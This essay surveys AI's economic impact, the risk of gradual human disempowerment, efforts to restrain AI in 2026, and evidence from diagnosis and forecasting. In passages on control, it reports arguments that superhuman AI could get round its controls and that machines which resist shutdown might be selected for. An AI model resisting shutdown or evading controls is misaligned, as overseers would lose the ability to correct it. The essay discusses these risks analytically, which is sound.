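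Now suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive labour, meaning work someone could do remotely at a computer, which makes it a third of GDP. Making all of that labour infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they use. GDP would rise by 50% if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

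The condition that "nothing else changes" is important because it rules out programmers, lawyers and accountants moving to other useful work when machines replace them. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* describes a related estimate that allows some of them to move. In that estimate, multiplying the remote workforce by 1,000 raises output 1.5- to 3-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, depending on how many workers change jobs, and 300-fold at an elasticity of 10. Because the elasticity has such a large effect and is so hard to measure, nobody can forecast growth with much confidence.

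Over the long run, machines take over more and more tasks, and Jones and Tonetti find three possible endings.

| Tasks that only people can do | Capital's share of income | Labour's share | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | Explodes |
| A small set, for good | 0% | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Always some, but a fraction shrinking towards zero | About 36% | About 64% | Speeds up, possibly without limit |

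Machines would do nearly all the work in this economy but earn nothing, because their work would be too plentiful to have a price, as with the farming machines. People would spend their money on the few things still scarce, which are the tasks that people do, and growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. People would receive the income and could bring the economy to a halt by going on strike.

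### How long the paths look alike

Jones and Tonetti simulate these endings at two speeds. In one simulation, the whole economy continues as American private business has since 1950, with machines improving at their tasks 3.6% a year faster than people do. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5% a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Since infinite income is impossible, something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth.

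If the slower simulation is right, people in 2090 could infer almost nothing from steady wages and ordinary growth about whether labour will still earn anything in 2400. The same applies to today's statistics.

The historical figures behind both speeds are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each one was automated in each decade. The estimates put the automated share for private business at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually happened half as fast, their lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%.

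Their March 2026 paper is a preliminary draft, and newer versions have somewhat different numbers. In Jones's slides from May, capital's stable share is 38.2% rather than 36%, and growth reaches 13% in the faster simulation, but the three endings are the same. A later version lowers the elasticity to 0.2. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's published essay assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs and finds that replacing it would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

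### The last human tasks

The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti also find that labour's share goes to zero if machines eventually take over every task. Restrepo always gets that result because he assumes that machines can do everything. The outcome depends on whether humans permanently keep any essential task.

Jones and Tonetti's candidates include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. They expect people to do these jobs for at least several decades. That is a reasonable guess, but it is irrelevant to the twenty-fifth century. A task can hold up the labour share for that long only if machines can never do it at any price and people can't go without it or replace it with something nearly as good. Few jobs seem to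 meet these conditions. A human brain runs on a finite amount of matter and energy, so it would be surprising if some essential skill were beyond every possible machine.

Jones and Tonetti's baseline is the middle ending, in which capital's share is near 36%. It requires machines to be completely useless at the last task and only slightly useful at the tasks just before it. Capital ends up with everything if machines are even slightly useful at the last task, and labour does if they are useless at a few more tasks. The baseline continues the past pattern, but there is no particular reason to expect the world to stay balanced there for centuries.

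Restrepo's result may hold even if machines cannot do everything. Thompson and colleagues show that growth can continue without limit if machines can do a set of tasks that is enough for growth by itself. Even if people kept the other tasks forever, labour's share of income would go to zero as long as the price of those tasks stayed bounded. Work that only people can do therefore protects labour's share only if it is also a bottleneck.

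### Work people want from people

The jobs most likely to remain human permanently are those in which the customer is paying for a human. Thompson and colleagues call this quality "humanness" and give athletes as their example. Restrepo argues, however, that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist with the skills of the world's best, available at any hour and never tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it.

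This is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but it doesn't work for sport. People still pay to watch sprinters, though a motorcycle is much faster than any of them.

If people always spent a fifth of their income on services from other people, whatever the price, labour's share of income could never fall below a fifth. Human attention would be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because its price would rise with income and no amount of compute could relieve it. His assumption that compute can replace all work would then be false, and so would his conclusion about the labour share. How much people will want to spend on services from other people therefore matters more than almost anything in the mathematics.

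Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. These services are now labour-intensive, which is encouraging, but people buy health care to be healthy and education largely to learn things or get jobs, so only part of this demand is for human company. Jones thinks that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve people. Even if they do, one singer can entertain millions, so a large market for human performers could support very few of them. Tastes can also change over generations, and children taught by machines might find human teachers slow and moody.

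Demand for human services also has to come from somebody with money. If people own the machines, they can spend the profits on human waiters, musicians and nurses. If machines came to own themselves, they might not want these services.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose checking machines' work as another lasting human job. Machines can work ever faster, but a person still needs time to find out whether the work is right and to take responsibility for it, so human checking limits how much useful output the economy gets. They also describe how this role could decline. Companies stop hiring beginners once machines do beginners' work, so fewer people become expert enough to check the machines' work. The remaining experts record their judgements, which become training data for the machines that replace them. Each company can also make money by skipping the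 checks and letting others bear the risk.

The last of these is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that checking will keep labour's share of income from falling. A true weak link is a part that production cannot do without, like the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If companies can sell unchecked work, checking is only a wise precaution that the market does not enforce. Governments could require it by law, so whether it continues depends more on politics than on the elasticity of substitution.

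### Bottlenecks that are not people

Shortages of resources other than labour may also limit growth. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, and Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Restrepo, however, expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Scarce materials would slow growth and could stop compute from expanding, in which case labour's share of income would be small but wouldn't fall to zero. Workers would still benefit little. If lithium were scarce, for example, the income would go to the owners of lithium mines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion about hardware. In their model, software and human thinking are both useless without machines to act on the world. Once AI can do all essential thinking by itself, chips and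 robots become the bottleneck, and their share of income rises towards 100%.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, makes this its main objection. It argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% for that year in Jones's fastest simulation. The robot forecast is bold and thinly supported, mainly by the rapid progress of AI on mental tasks and some demonstrations of robot dexterity. But the point about elasticity holds regardless of when the robots arrive.

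Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises how Jones and Tonetti's model handles innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model does not separately represent AI that improves AI. It also holds fixed the parameters that describe how research produces ideas, although better research tools might change them. Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to the slow-growing supply of human workers. He admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

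These are good reasons to distrust the slow simulation as a forecast for the next thirty years, but the history of self-driving cars supports Jones. They succeeded in a desert race in 2005 and still took about twenty years to become a business, because the last few problems were the hardest. Jones has also said that changes which take 30 years instead of five can be just as large in the end, so the dispute over speed matters much less for a question about centuries.

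The more important doubt about speed, raised by Thompson and colleagues, is that Restrepo simply assumes compute will grow, although chip improvements have slowed and may slow further. They cite a computer vision study that found human workers would stay cheaper for decades at many tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. People could therefore keep many jobs long after machines can do them.

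### A machine economy beside a human one

In Restrepo's model, people as a group become richer while their work becomes a negligible part of the economy. One can extend this to imagine two economies side by side. People own one and live much as they do now. Machines own the other, including its power stations, mines and factories, and reinvest most of what they earn.

If the machine economy starts at a hundredth of the size of the human economy and grows by 5% a year, while the human economy grows by 2%, people still have 85% of all income after a century. They have 23% after two centuries and less than 2% after three, although the human economy is by then 380 times its original size. A difference of three percentage points in growth is therefore enough to leave people with a small share of income within a few lifetimes, even if nobody takes anything from anyone else.

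A fully separate machine economy would need machines that own property. The law does not treat a program as an owner today, but a company run by machines could, in practice, hold property for them. Growiec and colleagues model this possibility by treating autonomous AI as a foreign investor. Profits that go to a machine have the same effect on the distribution of income among people as profits that go abroad.

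People would avoid becoming poorer only if they kept the resources they needed to live on. Restrepo's argument for the no-AGI zone assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If both economies need the same land, energy or metals, the richer one can bid up their prices, and a wage that used to pay for a house may no longer do so. He replies that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that people own the land. But only some people own land, and a tenant with no savings could lose more from higher rents than they gained from cheap machine-made goods.

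Everyone is born with one brain, so the capacity to earn wages is shared far more equally than ownership. On the usual scale of inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues give figures for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. If the labour share of income goes to zero and ownership stays as it is, most people will depend on transfers. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in the capital, or a basic income that rises with profits and is funded by taxes on capital.

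Either policy could keep people well off with almost no labour income, as long as governments can collect the money. This is already hard when the owners are humans who can hire good accountants to reduce their taxes. If machines owned themselves, a government could tax them only if it could still enforce payment.

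## Who would hold control, and whether societies could hold AI back

Whether governments could still collect such taxes depends on who holds control. That is not necessarily whoever does the work. A parliament, for example, can close a railway even if none of its members can drive a train.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts people as in control only if they can reliably achieve the goals they set. By this standard, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when a software failure stops food deliveries. People can also lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. A farmer with a self-steering tractor no longer controls its path across the field but still decides what to plant. To have control at the top, people need accurate information and some way to act on it, as well as the legal right to decide. If machines compiled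 a government's statistics, drafted its options and carried out its orders, ministers could keep every legal power and have little idea what they were choosing.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could take control away from people, with no machine plotting to seize it. Their argument has four steps:

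1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
2. Machines become better or cheaper at nearly all of it, including making decisions, art and companionship.
3. Organisations that replace people outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them, and people lose the means to change this.

Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying for looser rules. A state that gets its taxes from automated companies and its policing from machines has less to fear from a strike or a revolt. If machines also produce most of the news and entertainment, people may come to think this arrangement is normal.

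History gives some support to the idea that institutions serve the people they need, but need is only part of the explanation. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after needing millions of them to fight in the First World War. Governments funded by oil tend to be less democratic than those funded by taxes, and some writers fear that AI could bring a similar "intelligence curse", which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts as a real risk. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it still needs its workers for most other things. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. Those pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to receive pensions themselves.

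American working horses are the clearest case of workers whom machines replaced. Early machines increased demand for them. Railways needed horses to haul goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900. It peaked at around 26 million in the late 1910s. Then lorries and tractors took over hauling and ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. A horse can't work for less than the cost of its feed. Around 1915, growing that feed took up about a quarter of American cropland, and farmers who bought tractors could use the land for crops to sell. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might replace human workers in the same way.

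The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing, so they got no share of what the tractors earned. They couldn't vote to tax the tractors' owners, and they had no say in whether engineers built tractors. Breeders also bred fewer horses when demand fell, whereas employers don't decide how many children people have. But property and voting rights protect people only while a state enforces them. We can learn from the horses' fate what can happen to replaced workers who lack that protection, but not how long people would keep it.

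### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect replacement to be much slower and easier to steer. They made the case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. A new ability has to become a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

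Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures that show slow early adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Figures like these go out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so at least one barrier was the inconvenience of selecting them from a menu.

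The bigger limitation is that slow adoption only postpones replacement, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with the team behind a scenario about rapid AI progress, they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, but also expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. So they seriously disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about 2045, but perhaps not about whether machines could do most of the work in 2400.

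*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. For example, someone who studied horses in 1900 would have found that demand for them had risen through sixty years of new machines, and would have been badly wrong to expect the same of the next sixty.

### Lasting human control

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI even though nobody has solved alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with people's values and intentions. They think people can do this by limiting what a system may do and what it has access to, and that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think people will still have plenty to do in the long run, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

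*AI 2027* agrees that such controls work for weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, because a much cleverer system could find ways round them. Narayanan and Kapoor share its view that AI will not be a normal technology if "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, arrives within a decade. They also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. This is a large concession for a question about centuries, because they would have to be right about control for every system that anyone builds, including systems far beyond those they are willing to predict.

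Even if machines were perfectly obedient, companies would still compete to save money by skipping human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the law often prevents this. Doctors don't hand their decisions to ChatGPT, partly because they could lose a malpractice suit or their licence. This is a good answer as long as courts and regulators are independent of the companies they oversee and can understand what those companies do. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that states would be under the same pressure to automate, so courts and regulators might skip human checks too.

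*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how the change might begin. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with machines working alone. If the people using AI work faster but their output reflects their own values less well, they could still win, and more of the important work would then drift from what people want. The study distinguishes this from simply deferring to a machine, which can be sensible.

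*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, about who would lose control. It accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, but finds little reason to think that the people running the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, unless the machines were misaligned. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise thought that a few powerful humans, or plainly misaligned machines, were more likely to end up in charge. If a few humans did, control would still be in human hands, but that might not help most people.

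Formal power can outlast real power. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. A president who signed whatever the machines drafted might end up in a similar position. But English kings lost their power visibly, through a civil war, an execution and a deposition.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, and that they treat the public as onlookers. New machines have often met organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, since the workers now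 at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising, but also expects people who depend on the AI industry to form a bloc to defend it.

These examples also support Kulveit and colleagues in one respect. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, whereas the writers won because the studios could not yet make films without them. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people who want to secure lasting rights by threatening to stop work need to do it before machines can replace them.

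### Delegation with a working veto

People can hand decisions to machines without being disempowered if they can take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

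*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) examines how people could lose the ability to take back control even if engineers solve part of the technical problem. It assumes they can build AI that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent shutdown. Automated organisations could then run everything for an arbitrarily long time without permanently disempowering people, as long as people could still coordinate to use their vetoes. The post then describes eight ways the vetoes could fail.

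People could give up or lose the power to switch machines off. They might come to believe that using it was wrong, or want a machine they trusted to succeed them. They might remove the switch for fear that a hacker would use it. A law against shutting down AI arbitrarily could have the same effect. Selection could also weaken this power without anyone intending it. If some machines happen to get in the way of shutdown slightly more than others, they will last longer, and later generations of machines may inherit the tendency.

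In other cases people keep the veto, but using it would do too much harm. If hospitals, farms and the power grid all depend on machines, switching them off could kill people. Competition creates a similar problem. If two companies have handed everything to AI and the owners of both want to take charge again, whichever company does so alone loses its customers to the other. Each does best by waiting for the other to go first, so neither acts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the owners can escape it only through an agreement that both trust or a government that makes both act.

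A commenter under the post observed that people do not have this kind of control even now. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre, they still could not reliably make it happen, certainly not quickly. This is a fair reason not to compare the future with an imagined past in which the public decided everything. But elections and courts do allow decisions to be reversed slowly, which is enough to stop a mistake from becoming permanent.

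A veto therefore requires that people be able to live with the consequences of using it. A country could let machines run its power grid and still employ engineers who regularly practised running it by hand. In most years those engineers would produce nothing, and a country without them would save their wages. Societies do pay for similar precautions, such as fire brigades, but fires are common enough that people remember why they need them.

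### What societies have given up before

People could also keep control by refusing to build the machines. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a technology to an open door because people still decide whether to walk through it. A few times, whole societies have refused a technology or given one up after adopting it.

| Case | What people gave up | Who gave it up | How long | Whether defectors gained |
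|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Cloned babies | Dozens of countries by law, nearly all scientists by custom | Since 1997 | No confirmed defector |
| Nuclear power | Up to about a quarter of a country's electricity | Austria, Italy and Germany, among others | Since 1978, 1990 and 2023 respectively | Neighbours that kept it sold them electricity |
| Biological weapons | Weapons and the programmes to make them | The United States from 1969, most countries by treaty from 1975 | Over 50 years, with one huge breach | The Soviet Union, with no known military gain |
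| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Most military use and development | The shogun's government, for the whole country | About two centuries | No rival at home; foreign navies had far better guns by the 1850s |

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent. Scottish scientists announced the sheep Dolly in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so the obstacles to cloning a person are probably no longer mainly technical. There is still no confirmed human clone, even though the United States has no federal law against making one and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Societies have given up very little by holding back, because a cloned baby gives no country an advantage in trade or war, and infertile couples have other options. The related taboo against editing the genes of future children lasted until 2018,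 when one scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had done it. He went to prison and gained nothing, but children with edited genes had already been born.

Giving up nuclear power was a bigger sacrifice. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010 and closed the last of them in 2023. Austria finished building a reactor but never switched it on, because opponents won a referendum with 50.5% of the vote. These countries had substitutes, including coal, gas and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors. Countries that rejected nuclear power have also reconsidered fairly often. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase it out and dropped the plan about thirty years later. Belgium repealed its phase-out in 2025, and the Italian government approved a draft law that year to bring reactors back. So a democracy can give up a valuable technology for decades, but each new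 government can reopen the question, and none of these decisions stopped other countries from building reactors.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI because rivals had reason to fear each other's programmes. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the country already had nuclear weapons and his advisers thought germs unreliable in battle. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992. The treaty has no inspection system that could have exposed the programme. It survived the breach largely because the weapons were of so little use to the country that kept them. By contrast, a country that secretly kept advanced AI could use it every day to design products, write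 software or plan a war.

Japan's turn away from guns is the best-known case of a society giving up a technology, but it may not have happened as people usually tell it. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how Japan adopted firearms from the Portuguese in 1543, made them in huge numbers and then largely went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns did restrict gun-making to licensed workshops. But historians such as David Howell have since pointed out that Japanese villages kept many guns, mostly to protect their crops from boar and deer, and that the samurai kept theirs too. Guns stopped developing mainly because the wars had stopped. Japan had one government, few foreign contacts and no rival close enough to exploit its weakness. Those conditions ended when American warships arrived in 1853, and within about fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting each other with modern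 rifles.

In each of these cases, the people who held back had a substitute, expected little benefit from the technology, or had no dangerous rival. None of these conditions seems likely to apply to machines that could do most kinds of work. Restraint may still be possible, but it would have to depend much more on enforcement than it did in any of these cases.

### Restraint on AI in late 2026

The United States now restricts AI one model at a time. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had been public for three days. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreign users. Anthropic restored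 the models on 1 July. Meanwhile OpenAI, under government pressure, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted organisations, and said this should not become the long-term default.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the Trump administration's system for AI models amounts to licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reached the same view in June. The legal basis is weak. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory system unless it rested on a new or existing law. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), officials reportedly completed the framework in August but declined to publish it.

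These events show that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, which many people had doubted. It helps that only a few companies build such models. But the restriction on Anthropic lasted only 19 days, and it covered the release of models, not the training of stronger ones. The episode also shows how rivalry weakens restraint. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American limits could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors win. Opponents can make the same argument against any limit that only one country adopts.

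Companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This was a sacrifice for a company with strong competitors, but a brief one, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Internal standards can delay a model until the company has fixed its faults, but they don't give the company a reason to stop building better ones.

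China's plans make some international agreement look more plausible. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, November 2026). That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Two governments that both fear losing control have a reason to negotiate. But safety standards govern how AI is made, and neither government has proposed a permanent limit on what it can do. Jedlička expects American, European and Chinese rules to keep diverging because their institutions differ so much. That would make people less likely to lose control everywhere at once, but it would also make a uniform worldwide limit harder to reach.

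Some campaigners want to limit how capable AI becomes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Even this ban would be conditional, unlike the one on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, which has lasted for thousands of years.

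Inspectors could probably enforce a prohibition at first, because training a leading model takes many chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, and enough electricity to be hard to hide. Enforcement gets harder as chips improve. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $340,000 in twenty years. At some point inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as the largest companies, or governments would have to limit the chips themselves.

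Open-weight models also make AI harder to hold back, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and no government can recall every copy. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped one ranking of open-weight models. A worldwide limit could still stop companies from training anything stronger, but it could not take AI back below the level of the best model already in circulation, and that level rises every few months.

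## What present AI systems show

Any limit on AI would apply to machines that already outperform people at some demanding work. The clearest evidence comes from controlled tests that give people and machines the same problems, with known answers. Records of how people use AI are messier, but they include work that nobody would think to test.

### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. Most earlier medical AI took in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose questions, order tests, and revise their working diagnosis as results come in.

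The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short summary, and a separate AI model held the rest of the file and released findings only on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases, while doctors did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

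The first comparison somewhat favours the machine. The journal publishes these cases because they baffled people, and a general doctor who saw one would send the patient to a specialist, but Microsoft tested only individual doctors and no specialist teams. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary medicine, though they were also simulated, and most patients are less reliable sources than a file that answers every question accurately.

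An earlier study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, on records from a real emergency department. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases. Two experienced doctors who read the same records scored 55% and 50%. As TechSpot points out, the model worked only from text, without access to images, sounds or a patient's manner, all of which matter on a ward.

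None of this shows that patients would live longer. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and doctors assess them separately, but it has not given a start date.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful check on tests like these, because a model can't have read the answers during training if the events have not happened yet. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between AI programs ("bots") and ten professionals with strong records. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

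100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_professionals)

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell as low as −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, when they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for the summer. The summer gap between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935).

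A team of the ten best bots earned that score. A team of all 274 did much worse, at −12.1, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The professionals can also use AI in their research, so the result doesn't purely compare people with machines.

A separate contest, ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people with the best records in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two are now about level. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the news gives no reason to. This is a reasonable criticism of how some of the models work, but the reply also relies on the professionals' large lead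 at Metaculus, which had disappeared by this spring.

Most of these questions resolve within months. Skill at predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter may not carry over to questions that take decades to resolve.

### When human help stops helping

If people and machines are good at different things, a team of both should beat either alone. Chess was once the standard example. A year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs won largely because they knew which program to trust in each kind of position.

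That advantage has mostly gone. The best engines now have ratings around 800 points above the strongest human's. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value the gap gives the human an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)), or about 1%. At normal playing speeds, someone who overrules a top engine is much more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. In correspondence chess, which allows engines and gives players days for each move, people still choose openings and direct the search. Nearly all top-level correspondence games end in draws, so whatever the humans add is rarely enough to win, although this is partly because chess is probably a draw with perfect play.

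The pattern in chess also appears in other tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things, such as text or images.

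Simple arithmetic explains the losses. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects half of its 100 errors but also wrongly overrules a tenth of its correct answers. The reviewer gains 50 right answers and loses 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. This reviewer would raise accuracy only by overruling fewer than 5.6% of the correct answers. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99%, that limit drops to 0.5%. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it because the machine improved.

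Later medical experiments fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 could see its better answers but mostly didn't adopt them. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had more success with an AI that ran in the background at a chain of Nairobi clinics and warned clinicians when it detected a likely mistake. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Other doctors reviewed a sample and judged that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study, in which OpenAI took part, did not find a clear improvement in how patients fared.

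The design of a human-AI team matters a good deal. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI, which may be right, at least for now. The two are about equal at forecasting, and that is when a combination has most to offer. Chess players could have recommended the same kind of team twenty years ago, so the advice may not hold if AI becomes much better at forecasting than people.

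### Easy questions that machines get wrong

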